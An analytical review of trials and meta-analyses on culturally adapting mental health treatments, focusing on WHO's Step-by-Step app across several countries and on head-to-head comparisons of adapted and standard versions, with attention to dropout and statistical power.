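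An explanation can probably be too close to the patient's own or too far from it. Heim and Kohrt, following the psychotherapy researcher Bruce Wampold, say it should differ from the patient's view, but not so much that the patient rejects it. Someone who hears only her own view repeated has no new reason to try an exercise. The Albanian exercise, which starts with fate and ends with activities, fits this advice.

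Barrera and Castro's tests suggest a cautious rule of keeping a technique until there is evidence that it fails in the new group. The Lebanese read-through came close to providing such evidence. Heim and Kohrt argue that where people cannot afford to become inactive, behavioural activation might not be the best first choice for depression. The Lebanese team kept the technique but put more emphasis on enjoyable activities. That may have been enough, since participants did describe people giving up pleasures.

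Heim and Kohrt propose giving two groups the same exercise with different explanations. If the group given the culturally familiar explanation improves more, the explanation matters. Equal improvement would mean that the exercise itself produces the benefit. Apps suit such experiments because every user in a group sees the same words.

### What adaptation costs

Published accounts give more figures for time than for money. *From research to real-life implementation* reports that adapting and testing Step-by-Step in Lebanon took five years, including the trials. The Albanian discussion groups alone took about 25 hours, not counting transcription, and Shala and colleagues warn that each extra participant, draft and decision-maker adds another round of revisions. For economic reasons, WHO plans only minimal surface changes when it offers Step-by-Step in poorer settings.

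The work took a year at the online clinic in Saskatchewan. Sapkota and colleagues paid a former patient and four community representatives $50 each per meeting, or at most $1,250 for the five formal meetings. The researchers' and therapists' salaries must have come to far more, but the published account does not include them.

That clinic could not have followed Bernal's list for every group it serves. Canada's census records more than 450 ethnic origins, and Sapkota and colleagues point out that adapting all eight elements for each would be expensive and require sweeping generalisations. Instead, they added material on stigma and on how culture affects mental health, varied the case stories and pictures, and replaced English idioms with plainer descriptions. They also raise the option of fully adapting a programme only where the original has proved a poor fit. This would save much work,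 but some patients would first have to go through a programme that did not suit them.

### How well grounded are the frameworks?

Naeem and colleagues argue that the early guidelines, including Bernal's, came from American therapists' personal experience with Latino and Chinese patients, not from research on culture. They add that, as far as they know, nobody had used the guidelines to produce a therapy that then passed a randomised trial. They have their own framework to promote, and it also draws on therapists' experience. For *Psychologists experience of cognitive behaviour therapy in a developing country* (2010), members of the group interviewed psychologists in Pakistan. But they also interviewed patients, families and community leaders, and they asked university students in Pakistan whether CBT agreed with their values. The students had few objections on personal grounds and more on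 family, social and especially religious grounds. A therapist who sees only the patients who come to a clinic could easily miss these objections.

The lists that researchers compile from past studies have a different weakness. Heim and Kohrt object that Chu and Leino could record only what adapters had already done, so they would miss anything that everyone had overlooked. The 17 components have the same limitation. Spanhel and colleagues gave one point for each component a team had considered, so the score does not reflect the depth of the changes. The Lebanese and Albanian versions both scored 17, though only the Albanian team had built a new exercise around local explanations. The score also showed no clear link with how well programmes worked, but that analysis covered only about 15 programmes.

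Many teams work without a framework or don't report what they did. Only 20 of the 42 internet programmes drew on a framework. In *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments*, Chowdhary and colleagues (2014) found that about a third of 20 controlled studies of adapted depression treatments did not explicitly describe the adaptation process.

Only a head-to-head trial could show whether the Southampton group's interviews add anything to standard CBT. Heim and Kohrt put local concepts of distress at the centre of their framework, but they accept that experiments may find that adapting to these concepts makes no difference.

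## One programme in several countries: the trials of WHO Step-by-Step

Researchers have run randomised trials of Step-by-Step, WHO's self-help programme for depression, with Syrians in Lebanon, Egypt, Germany and Sweden, with the general population of Lebanon, and with Chinese students. All the trials compared the programme with some form of usual care, so they cannot show whether adapting it made it work better. The trials with Syrians show how the programme performs when people from the same country use it in very different places.

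### What users do

Users read or listen to an illustrated story about someone with depression who gets help from a doctor. The programme has a short introduction and then five sessions of about 20 minutes each. At the end of each session, the doctor speaks directly to the user and explains an exercise to try before the next session opens three or four days later.

The main technique is behavioural activation. Users pick small activities, such as a walk or a cup of tea, and put them in a planner that sends reminders. Later they break a bigger task into steps. They also practise slow breathing, list things they are grateful for, learn to talk to themselves more kindly, get back in touch with people and note the warning signs of a relapse.

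Users choose whether the main character is a man or a woman, married with children or single, and can make the character look Lebanese, Syrian or Palestinian.

### Lebanon, with a weekly helper

Two parallel trials in Lebanon recruited people between December 2019 and July 2020, during mass protests, an economic collapse and the start of the pandemic. Participants had at least moderate depression on the PHQ-9 questionnaire and trouble with daily functioning. Half got the programme and a helper who phoned or messaged them for up to 15 minutes a week. The helpers, who had never worked in mental health care, had five days of training and a psychologist supervising them. The comparison group got a short text about depression and a list of clinics.

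*Effects of a WHO-guided digital health intervention for depression in Syrian refugees* (Cuijpers, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 569 Syrians. Eight weeks after the start, the programme group was ahead by 0.48 on depression and 0.35 on daily functioning. Three months later the gaps were 0.61 and 0.45. Cuijpers, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Correction*, fixed the article's table of average scores, which had mistakenly included people from the parallel trial. In the correct table, the average depression score fell from 16.3 to 10.8 in the programme group and from 16.5 to 13.6 in the comparison group, so the comparison group improved about half as much without the programme.

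Of the 569 participants, 322 answered the questionnaires at eight weeks and 280 did so three months later. At eight weeks, 50% of the programme group answered, compared with 63% of the comparison group. If people who did not benefit from the programme were the most likely to stop answering, the results would overstate its effect. The researchers therefore estimated how small the benefit could be if uneven dropout had inflated it as much as possible. The result was less than one point on the 27-point depression scale, a difference that could be due to chance. A moderate benefit is the best estimate, but the trial does not rule out a very small one.

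The parallel trial had 680 participants, about 90% of them Lebanese. They were younger and much better educated than the Syrians, and most were single. *Guided digital health intervention for depression in Lebanon* (Cuijpers, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found effects of 0.71 on depression and 0.43 on functioning at eight weeks. Even more people were missing from this trial (65%), but the benefit for depression remained in the worst-case calculation. After three months, the effect on depression was 0.52, while the effect on functioning had shrunk to 0.17, which could be chance.

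The Lebanese and Syrian results are compatible with the same underlying effect, since the plausible range for the effect on depression was 0.45 to 0.97 in the Lebanese trial and 0.26 to 0.70 in the Syrian one. They therefore don't show that the programme suited the Lebanese better. Syrians were also more likely to finish all five sessions (32%, against 19% in the general population).

### Egypt, Germany and Sweden, with help on request

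Weekly calls need a team of trained and supervised helpers, which limits how many people a programme can serve. For the next three trials, the researchers replaced the calls with a message button. They used the content adapted in Lebanon and did not tailor it further to the new countries. The comparison group got a short information session taken from the programme and could use whatever care was available.

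Burchert, Alkneme and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a self-guided digital mental health self-help intervention for Syrian refugees*, recruited 538 Syrians in Egypt. The helpers were Syrian refugees with a background in psychology, and they replied to messages within 48 hours. Only 25 of the 266 people in the programme group wrote to them, typically once, and often about logging in or the internet connection. Three months after the programme ended, the effect size was 0.22 for both distress and functioning. However, the researchers had to estimate scores for people who stopped answering, and the benefit became indistinguishable from chance when they raised the estimates in the programme group by 2% or 3%.

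Burchert, Alkneme and colleagues (2026) reported the trials in Germany and Sweden in *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees*, published in May 2026. They randomly assigned 559 people in Germany and 184 in Sweden, where they had hoped for 532. When they analysed all participants in their assigned groups, they found no reliable effect in either country on distress, functioning, post-traumatic stress or the problems participants had named themselves.

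In the programme group, 86% of participants in Germany and 82% in Sweden gave up before finishing four of the five sessions. More than a third of the German group never got past the introduction. Three months after the programme ended, only 31% of all participants in Germany and 26% in Sweden answered the questionnaires.

The table gives effect sizes three months after the programme ended. The researchers had chosen this as the main point of comparison for Egypt, Germany and Sweden. A minus sign means the comparison group did better.

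| Participants | Number | Helper contact | Depression or distress | Daily functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrians in Lebanon | 569 | Weekly | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| General population, Lebanon | 680 | Weekly | 0.52 | 0.17 (could be chance) |
| Syrians in Egypt | 538 | On request | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Syrians in Germany | 559 | On request | 0.15 (could be chance) | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| Syrians in Sweden | 184 | On request | −0.16 (could be chance) | −0.20 (could be chance) |
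| Chinese students in Macau | 285 | Weekly | 0.16 (could be chance) | Not measured |

### Why the people who finished cannot rescue the result

Burchert and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who took part as the researchers intended. It combined Germany and Sweden and compared 58 people who had finished at least four sessions with 264 people in the comparison group who had finished their single information session. After three months the 58 were less distressed than the 264, with an effect size of 0.31.

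This comparison is no longer random. The 58 were 15% of the 394 people in their group, while the 264 were 76% of theirs. Someone who gets through four sessions alone probably has more time, more energy or more faith in self-help than the average person who downloads an app, and such people may recover faster with or without the app. Others may have kept going because they were already feeling better. A fair test would compare the 58 with the people in the other group who would have finished four sessions given the chance, but nobody knows who those people are. The groups had similar distress scores at the start, but that doesn't show they were equally likely to persist.

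Even if the 0.31 were entirely real, and only the finishers benefited, the average benefit across everyone who received the app would be about 0.05, because the other 85% would have gained nothing. A refugee service paying for the app would get that average benefit. Burchert and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory and take it as a hint that getting more people to finish might help. It may, but only if finishing causes the improvement.

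### Was it the helpers or the country?

The trials don't establish that the programme works with a weekly helper and barely works without one, because the host country and several other things changed along with the guidance between Lebanon and the other three countries. The Lebanese trials took only people with depression, which is what Step-by-Step mainly treats, while the later ones took anyone with raised distress. The story was written for life in Lebanon. Syrians in Lebanon also had less schooling and much higher unemployment than those in Germany and Sweden, and it is hard to say in which direction that would affect the results.

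The trials in Egypt, Germany and Sweden are more comparable because they shared the content, the message button and the design. Any difference between their results must therefore come from the setting, the usual care or the way people joined, rather than from guidance. In Egypt, staff of the charity Caritas approached people and helped them with the study on site. In Germany and Sweden, recruitment ran mostly through social media, and later through Syrian influencers. The Egyptian trial may therefore have had some human guidance after all, at the point where most people give up. The completion rates are consistent with this, as 37% of participants completed at least four sessions in Egypt and 14% did in Germany.

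The programme groups improved by about the same amount in all three countries. On the distress scale, which runs from 1 to 4, they improved by 0.28 points in Egypt, 0.27 in Germany and 0.29 in Sweden, while the comparison groups improved by 0.13, 0.17 and 0.41. The Swedish result looks worse mainly because the comparison group there improved more, and chance could easily account for that, since only 29 people in that group were still answering. Egypt's "small effect" and Germany's "no effect" on distress are close to being the same result on either side of a statistical threshold.

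For daily functioning, however, the programme group did two points better than the comparison group in Egypt and one point worse in Germany, on a scale from 12 to 60. The programme group improved by about 2.5 points in both countries, but the comparison group improved by 3.4 points in Germany and only 0.5 in Egypt.

Better usual care in Germany might explain that, though the evidence is mixed. Germany has more services than Egypt, but newly arrived refugees can get only restricted care for about a year and a half, and then face waiting lists and a shortage of interpreters. In Egypt, 58% of those who answered had used some service during the six weeks, mostly general practitioners and nurses. If better care were the reason, distress should also have improved more in the German comparison group than in the Egyptian one, but it improved only slightly more.

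There is better evidence for guidance outside these comparisons. In the two direct comparisons that Harrer and colleagues cite, guidance added about as much as the difference between the results in Lebanon and Egypt. Lebanon's national roll-out, which began as a pilot in 2021, also suggests that guidance helps. According to *From research to real-life implementation*, 32.7% of users who chose phone calls completed the programme, against 15.2% of those who chose messages and 2.9% of those who wanted no support. But users chose their own type of support, and those who agreed to a weekly phone call were probably more motivated to begin with.

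Guidance does not guarantee a large effect. Li, Sit and colleagues (2024), in *A WHO digital intervention to address depression among young Chinese adults*, tested a version for students at the University of Macau, with scenes from university life, new characters, and text in both traditional and simplified Chinese. Fellow students phoned participants for 15 minutes a week. The researchers analysed 285 of the 371 people who enrolled, leaving out 86 who did not finish the first questionnaires or download the full app. The effect on depression was 0.35 at the end of the programme and 0.16 three months later, when it could have been due to chance. The benefit for general wellbeing was smaller, about 0.30, but it lasted. Many of the students had only mild symptoms, which left less room to improve. Some also missed the weekly guidance, as 29% of the dropouts who gave a reason said they had never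 made contact with their supporter.

Guidance probably explains a good part of the difference between Lebanon and the rest, but the country comparison alone does not justify that conclusion. The straightforward test is to randomly assign Syrians in one country to either weekly calls or the message button, and Burchert and colleagues call for trials of this kind.

### Why people stopped

*Feasibility and uptake of a digital mental health intervention for depression* (Abi Ramia, Abi Hana and colleagues, 2024) draws on 34 interviews about the Lebanese trials, 14 with people who had used the programme and the rest with staff and partner organisations. People usually stopped because they were busy, forgot their passwords, had slow internet or had no space left on their phones. The study's long questionnaires and late payments also put some people off, and staff thought that others had signed up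 only for the money.

Culture came up less often. One Syrian woman said she could not relate to the exercise on seeking support because women in Arab culture learn to keep their feelings to themselves and not to cry in front of others. Another Syrian participant was ashamed to share feelings but relieved to find them in the story. Users generally liked the characters and found them realistic, though one helper thought the Syrians had more serious problems than those in the story.

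A representative of one partner organisation doubted that people with depression would take to Step-by-Step, because people whose lives are getting worse want solutions and the programme offers ways to cope with symptoms. This seems to me the most serious objection. Participants in the Egyptian trial most often named practical problems as what troubled them most, whether they finished (35%) or not (40%). Yet WHO had left problem-solving out of the app. The remaining exercises still had some use, since many users said they kept doing the breathing exercise, but a Syrian who cannot pay the rent may reasonably expect more help than a mood tracker provides.

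All 14 users said the programme would not work properly without the helpers. Helpers noticed that people who chose messages were more likely to disengage than those who chose calls. At the start, helpers made an "oral contract" with each user, who promised to keep up with the sessions. In Egypt, participants often said they wanted to reach a mental-health professional, which may be one reason so few pressed the message button. Burchert and colleagues also suggest that people used to doctors taking the lead may have waited for the helper to contact them.

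Only four of the 14 users interviewed had dropped out, so the accounts of why people leave come largely from those who stayed and from staff. The project's own coordinator and clinical supervisor interviewed the users, which may have discouraged complaints. Some who left may already have got what they needed. Several users said they planned activities in a paper diary or carried on with the exercises after finishing, and the app recorded none of this.

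### Versions for other migrants and for WhatsApp

If the Lebanese story fits Germany badly, one remedy is to write a story about life in Germany. Burchert and colleagues suggest this and point to the Albanian version for migrants in Switzerland and Germany as a model. An older Dutch trial shows that this may not be enough. In *Internet-Based, Culturally Sensitive, Problem-Solving Therapy for Turkish Migrants With Depression*, Ünlü Ince and colleagues (2013) adapted a Dutch online course for Turkish migrants in the Netherlands. The course taught problem-solving and came with guidance, so it had much of what the Syrian app in Germany lacked.

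Researchers randomly assigned 96 adults to the course or a waiting list. After six weeks, the groups did not differ reliably in depressive symptoms, though 33% of people in the course had recovered, against 9% on the waiting list. 42% of participants had not answered the questionnaire. As a rule of thumb, a trial with 48 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, even if nobody drops out. The trial therefore does not establish whether the course worked, but it shows that guidance and a story about their own community will not necessarily keep migrants in a study.

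Step-by-Step also has a version for Filipinos working abroad. Garabiles, Harper Shehadeh and Hall (2019), in *Cultural Adaptation of a Scalable World Health Organization E-Mental Health Program*, checked whether users understood the content, could relate to it and found any of it offensive, and whether the new version was still complete. The protocol *A digital mental health intervention to reduce depressive symptoms* sets out a pilot trial among Filipino workers in Macau, with support similar to that in Egypt, Germany and Sweden.

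In India the charity Kaya Guides delivers the programme through WhatsApp to young adults with moderate to severe depression. Its founder, Rachel Abbott, describes a chatbot that sends videos in Hindi, with a weekly 15-minute call from a trained supporter for five to eight weeks. About 27% of the 103 people in its pilot completed the programme, and 72% of those cut their depression score by at least half. That is around 20 people, or roughly a fifth of those who began. Some who quit must have improved too, so the true figure is probably higher. The 72% can't be compared directly with the 37% among Syrians in Lebanon, which covers everyone in the programme group. The pilot also had no comparison group to show how many would have improved anyway. Among the Syrians, 13% of those who got only a leaflet and a list of clinics cut their score by at least half.

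Step-by-Step is now available nationwide in Lebanon and Thailand, according to WHO's *Public health round-up* (2026). Kaya Guides has used the result for Syrians in Lebanon, 0.48, to project how much its work will help people in India. Its weekly calls are a reason to expect a result closer to Lebanon's than to Germany's. But the Macau students also had weekly calls, and the benefit for their depression had mostly faded within three months.

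## Trials that compare adapted and standard versions directly

Measuring what adaptation adds requires head-to-head trials or similar studies in which only the adaptation differs between the groups. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services* (Healey, Stager and colleagues, 2017) reviews 31 such studies, selected from more than 7,600 records. All were published in the United States, most often about preventive care, such as getting people to eat more fruit or give up smoking. In 17 of the 31, the adapted version did significantly better on at least one outcome. Some of these results could be due to chance, because a study with ten unrelated outcomes has about a 22% chance of finding one even if the adaptation is useless. Chance is unlikely to explain all 17, but no type of adaptation helped consistently, and some results favoured the standard version.

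It is hard to keep the adapted and standard versions the same in every other respect. *Assessing the Cultural Fit of a Digital Sleep Intervention for Refugees* describes a German sleep course with three modules and a four-module version adapted for refugees. If refugees did better on the adapted version, that might be because they got more treatment.

Reviewers often compare separate trials instead of adapted and standard versions tested in the same trial. Tandon, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 23 trials and concluded that deep adaptations consistently had dropout below 11%, while surface adaptations such as translation had dropout of up to 56%. The trials they list don't fit this conclusion very well. The programme with 56% dropout was a sleep course for international students, and its developers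 had gone beyond translation by removing one technique, halving the course's length and rewriting the examples. A programme for American Indian and Alaska Native people had 49% dropout, although Native clinicians and community reviewers had helped to design it. The trials also covered different disorders and offered different amounts of human support, and either could affect dropout.

### The Albanian trial

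Heim and colleagues randomly assigned 222 Albanian speakers in Switzerland and Germany to the surface or the deep version of Hap-pas-Hapi. Both were in Albanian, but only the deep version had the new introductory exercises on symptoms, fate and family goals. The researchers expected these exercises to weaken the belief that illness is a matter of destiny and to strengthen users' bond with the programme, so that more people would continue and recover. They needed 320 people to complete the starting questionnaires, but only 97 did.

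| Stage | Surface version | Deep version |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned | 112 | 110 |
| Completed the starting questionnaires | 47 | 50 |
| Completed the introduction | 24 | 23 |
| Completed session three | 5 | 6 |
| Completed session five | 4 | 5 |
| Answered the final questionnaires | 9 | 9 |

More than half the participants left during the starting questionnaires, before seeing anything that differed between the versions. Of those who got further, about half in each group finished the introduction, which contained nearly all the deep changes. The new exercises did not visibly help more people finish it, though they also gave people more to do before the first session.

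The comparison of five people with six is very imprecise. Among the 97 who completed the questionnaires, the figures are compatible with the deep version raising the share who reached session three by 14 percentage points or lowering it by 11. The researchers did not analyse symptoms because only 18 people answered the final questionnaires. The trial therefore does not show whether deep adaptation makes the programme work better.

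### Why so few people took part

The team had advertised on social media and on a television programme for Albanians abroad, visited associations, handed out flyers at a mosque and paid community members to help people sign up. Some psychiatrists installed the app on their own phones to show patients, but only one of the 145 participants who said where they had heard about the study named a health worker. In the first month, 31 people completed the starting questionnaires. From October 2020, four months in, no more than six people did so in any month, and the funding ran out in July 2021.

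For *Why Did Our Trial Not Work Out?* (Heim, Ademi and colleagues, 2024), two Albanian-speaking students interviewed 17 people who had not been in the trial. The interviewees looked at the advertisements and worked through the introduction of the deep version. Some thought the app was a way to message a psychologist. Several said a Facebook post would never get them to download an app, and they wanted to know what would happen to their data. One man said the offer of 30 francs for taking part made him feel used.

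Younger participants wanted a French or German version and doubted that their parents would download a self-help app. Several older participants could not relate to the main character's story. One disliked being told that a quarter of the world's population has such problems, because it made them feel like one of two billion people whom nobody would look after. The team had adapted the programme mainly to the ideas of first-generation immigrants, who were the least likely to use it. The trial's participants were 30 years old on average, and about a quarter had been born in Switzerland or Germany.

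All the participants said the app was useful for other people but they would not use it themselves. That may reflect stigma, as Heim and colleagues believe, but nobody had checked whether these 17 people were distressed, and someone who feels well doesn't need the app. Some were also friends of the interviewers and may not have wanted to admit to problems. The lack of weekly calls may also have contributed to dropout. The Albanian trial offered help only on request, as did the trials with Syrians in Germany and Sweden, where most people also gave up on the programme.

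### Standard and adapted CBT for South Asian Canadians

*Feasibility and Acceptability of Online Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, published in May 2025, reports a trial in which Farooq Naeem, who helped develop the Southampton framework, and colleagues randomly assigned 146 Canadians of South Asian origin with depression or anxiety to standard or adapted CBT. Therapists worked one-to-one with participants by video for 8 to 12 weekly sessions, so the trial tests adapting a therapist's work more than adapting an app. Hardly anyone dropped out, with 138 people answering the questionnaires at the end of therapy and the same number six months later.

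Symptoms fell by about the same amount in both groups. On a 42-point scale of anxiety and depression, the adapted group went from 24.0 to 15.3 by the end of therapy and the standard group from 24.1 to 15.9. Six months later the scores were 15.5 and 16.0. The published effect size for the difference is 0.26, which seems too high, because dividing a gap of about half a point by the spread of scores in the same article gives roughly 0.1.

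Patients in the adapted group were more satisfied, scoring 140.8 on a questionnaire about the service against 126.7 in the standard group, an effect size of nearly 0.6. They also rated their working relationship with the therapist higher, with an effect size of about 0.4. The therapists' own ratings differed most, with an effect size of about 1.

The adaptation may not have caused these differences. Each version had its own three therapists, and only those in the adapted group got extra training and supervision in cultural sensitivity. One unusually warm therapist or the extra training could produce a gap in satisfaction even if the manual made no difference. Having more therapists in each group would have helped, but recruiting more patients would not have solved the problem. The therapists also knew which version they were delivering, so their own ratings are the weakest of the three pieces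 of evidence. Naeem supervised both groups, which the researchers mention as a possible source of bias.

The trial is also a poor guide to what adaptation would do for, say, a recent immigrant from rural Punjab who speaks little English. Nearly half the participants were Canadian-born, their average age was about 31, and more than 80% had a college or university education. Almost all had referred themselves. The therapy was in English, and although interpreters were available, people who would have needed one did not want a third person in the room. Standard CBT may already suit people like these participants fairly well, and the researchers did not measure how far each person had adopted Canadian ways.

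### An insomnia course for Black women

The most informative comparison of two digital versions in this group of studies concerns insomnia. Zhou, Ritterband and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Culturally Tailored, Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, randomly assigned 333 Black women in the United States to an automated six-session course, a version of that course tailored to Black women, or educational material about sleep. According to Psychiatric News' *Tailoring Internet CBT for Insomnia to Black Women* (2022), the tailored version showed only Black people, used Black actors for the patients' stories and had Black female sleep physicians as its experts. It also acknowledged the circumstances in which some Black women develop insomnia. Most of these are surface adaptations.

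After six months, insomnia scores had fallen by 10.0 points on a 28-point scale with the standard course, 9.3 with the tailored one and 3.6 with the educational material. But more women finished the tailored course (78%) than the standard one (65%).

Women who finished either course improved by 10.4 points, and those who didn't finish improved by 6.2. The researchers concluded that tailoring could do a great deal of good across a whole population if it gets more people to finish. As with the Syrians who finished Step-by-Step, the women who kept going might have improved more anyway. If finishing does add 4.2 points, getting an extra 13% of women to finish would raise the average improvement by less than 0.6 points, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect. The equal symptom scores are therefore consistent with the researchers' argument, although the benefit would be modest for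 the average user.

All the women already belonged to a long-running study of Black women's health, and their average age was about 60. They were probably more willing than most people to stick with a research project. Tailoring might matter more for people who are less patient with researchers, though the Albanian trial gives little reason to expect this.

### The Saskatchewan course before and after adaptation

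*Satisfaction, engagement, and outcomes in internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (Sapkota, Valli and colleagues, 2024) is a non-randomised study from the online clinic in Saskatchewan. It compared 41 people from minority backgrounds who took the adapted Wellbeing Course in the second half of 2022 with 134 who had taken the standard course in the preceding six months. Just over half of each group were Indigenous. The two groups improved by nearly the same amount, with before-and-after effect sizes of about 1.2 for both depression and anxiety. On average, people completed 3.8 of the five lessons in the adapted course and 4.0 in the standard one. Of those who answered the final questions, 82% were satisfied with the adapted course and 75% with the standard one, but only 22 people in the adapted group answered, so the gap could easily be chance.

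This design is weaker than a randomised trial because the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. They were similar in age, education and initial symptoms, but they signed up at different times of year. The clinic had also trained its therapists and tried to improve its outreach as part of the adaptation. If the outreach brought in people who were more doubtful about therapy, equal results would understate the benefit of the adapted course. The new users may instead have been people who liked the look of the new material, which would make the course appear better than it is.

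The effect sizes of 1.2 are not evidence that either version works, because there was no untreated group. People tend to seek help when they feel especially bad, and many improve without treatment, as the comparison group did in the trial with Syrians in Lebanon.

### How many people it takes

If adaptation adds 0.2 standard deviations to a programme's effect, a trial comparing the adapted and standard versions needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A gain of that size would be worth having, since digital programmes for depression beat usual care by only about 0.4 on average. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For that 80% chance, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the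 1.96 needed to reach the usual threshold plus 0.84 so that four results in five exceed it. For a difference of 0.2, the standard error must therefore be about 0.071, which gives an *n* of about 390.

Those 390 people per group have to answer the final questionnaires, so a trial must recruit more to allow for dropout. The median loss in the trials that Tandon and colleagues reviewed was 18%, which would raise the number to about 480 per group. The 65% loss in the trial among the general population of Lebanon would raise it to about 1,100. At the rate of loss in the Albanian trial, the researchers would have needed more than 4,800 people per version, and they had about 110. Recruiting more people would make up for the lost precision but would not correct the bias that arises if different kinds of people drop out of the two groups.

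A trial also needs more participants when people answer the questionnaires but abandon the programme. If only half of each group reaches the part of the programme that was adapted, a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations for those people averages out to 0.1 across the whole group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600 people per version.

The next table shows the results of the same formula for the four studies, assuming everyone answered. The true figures would be a little better where researchers adjusted for people's starting scores and worse where people dropped out.

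| Study | Adapted | Standard | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | Difference found in symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian speakers | 110 (deep) | 112 (surface) | 0.38 | Not analysed |
| South Asian Canadians | 75 | 71 | 0.46 | About 0.1 in favour of adapted (could be chance) |
| Black women with insomnia | 110 | 108 | 0.38 | 0.7 points in favour of standard (could be chance) |
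| Saskatchewan (not randomised) | 41 | 134 | 0.50 | Close to zero |

None of these studies was large enough to detect a benefit of 0.2 reliably. The Albanian trial, with 18 people answering at the end, could have detected only a difference of about 1.3 or larger, more than three times what a whole digital programme typically achieves over usual care.

The Canadian researchers write that adapted CBT is as effective as standard CBT, but their results are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 0.3 for the standard version to one of about 0.4 for the adapted version. To show that two treatments are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. The Canadian trial was a pilot planned around a difference of 0.68, and its results do make a difference that large unlikely.

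The insomnia trial sets a tighter limit on the benefit of tailoring. Its published ranges imply that the tailored course was at best about one point better than the standard one. The standard course was itself 6.4 points better than the educational material, so tailoring is unlikely to have added more than a sixth of the programme's benefit. This result applies to a mostly surface adaptation for English-speaking Americans. Deep adaptation for people with a very different idea of what is wrong with them might do more, and the Albanian trial was designed to test that.

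### Satisfaction without greater improvement

None of the adaptations in the four studies reliably reduced symptoms more than the standard version did. If two versions work equally well and cost the same, a service should offer the one people prefer, but adapted versions cost more. A service with a limited budget could instead spend the extra money on human guidance, which has a better record in direct comparisons.

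A common argument is that satisfaction helps recovery indirectly, because satisfied patients stay longer. The Canadian article cites research linking satisfaction with higher completion and better outcomes, and other work that disputes the link. Attendance differed only slightly in the trial itself, where 56 of 75 patients in the adapted group and 50 of 71 in the standard group attended at least eight sessions. The insomnia course, which used new pictures, actors and presenters, did get more women to finish. That result is better evidence for cheap surface changes than for years of interviews.

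A better argument for adaptation is that it could attract people who would otherwise stay away. None of these studies tested this, because a trial randomises only people who have already come forward. Attracting more people could matter more than a small difference in symptoms. If an adapted programme helps each user no more than the standard one but draws in 50% more people, it does 50% more good. South Asian Canadians with major depression are 85% less likely to seek treatment than white Canadians who have it, according to earlier research that the Canadian team cites.

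To test whether adaptation leads more people to start a programme, researchers could randomly choose which clinics or districts offer the adapted version and compare how many people start. Sign-ups for an ordinary trial are a poor measure of this because they also depend on how people feel about research. For ethical reasons, the Albanian team had to advertise a study rather than an app. In Saskatchewan, Sapkota and colleagues intend to examine whether more people from minority groups now use the course. They say low use so far may partly reflect resilience or a preference for other kinds of support.

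## What the pooled analyses show and where they mislead

When single trials are too small to settle a question, researchers often combine them in a meta-analysis, averaging their effect sizes and giving more weight to the more precise trials. Since 2006, researchers have published more than a dozen meta-analyses of culturally adapted treatments, and most of the averages appear to favour adaptation. However, most of the trials compared an adapted programme with a waiting list, ordinary care or some other treatment, not with the original version.

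### The favourable case

Griner and Smith's *Culturally Adapted Mental Health Interventions* (2006) averaged the results of 76 studies and found an effect size of 0.45 in favour of adapted treatments. Treatments aimed at one cultural group were four times as effective as those for mixed groups, and treatments in the clients' own language were twice as effective as those in English.

Ten years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) combined 78 studies with nearly 14,000 participants, 95% of whom were not European American. The average effect was 0.67. In the 16 studies that counted recoveries, the odds of recovering were 4.7 times as high with an adapted treatment as in the comparison group. Unlike Griner and Smith, Hall and colleagues found no clear advantage for treatment in languages other than English.

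Other averages fall in a similar range. *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma* cites an overview of meta-analyses whose results ran from 0.23 to 0.75. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* reports 0.72 for 16 trials of depression treatments, in which the adaptations mostly changed the language, the setting and the therapist.

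These results share many of the same studies, so together they provide less independent evidence than their number would imply. Hall and colleagues took 60 of their 78 studies, including all 16 of those depression trials, from eleven earlier meta-analyses.

### What the comparison groups received

*No implementation without cultural adaptation*, an article about brief therapies in humanitarian emergencies, cites Griner and Smith's 0.45 as the advantage of adapted over unadapted treatment. The figure doesn't support a claim that strong. Hall and colleagues point out that no earlier meta-analysis had separately examined trials comparing an adapted treatment with the unadapted version of the same treatment. They did this themselves.

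| Comparison group | Studies | Average effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment or a waiting list | 34 | 0.81 | 0.56 to 1.05 |
| Other care that did not follow a manual | 25 | 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.89 |
| The same treatment, unadapted | 9 | 0.52 | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| A different treatment that followed a manual | 10 | 0.45 | 0.01 to 0.90 |

Only the comparison in the third row isolates the effect of the adaptation. A trial of adapted CBT against muscle relaxation, for example, might favour CBT simply because CBT is the better treatment for the disorder.

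An often-cited analysis of 21 studies by Benish, Quintana and Wampold (2011) found an advantage of 0.32 for adapted over unadapted therapy. It has the same problem, because the two therapies in a study could differ in more than their cultural fit.

### The nine direct comparisons

The case for adaptation therefore rests mostly on the 0.52 estimate, which comes from an odd mix of nine studies, all done in the United States. Four treated children or adolescents, with social skills training, family therapy, parent–child therapy and lessons built around heroic role models. The adults received CBT, skills training, exposure therapy, video feedback or a directive style of counselling. Two of the nine studies were unpublished dissertations. None tested a self-help app, and only one tested a general course of CBT.

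The 0.52 figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If adapted treatment beats no treatment by 0.81 and its own standard version by 0.52, the standard version should beat no treatment by only about 0.29. Standard treatments would then do little for minority patients, yet Hall and colleagues write that there is no evidence these treatments are ineffective. They also found that adapted treatments did about as well as standard treatments do in other meta-analyses. The subtraction may be invalid because the rows come from different trials with different patients, or the 0.52 may be too high.

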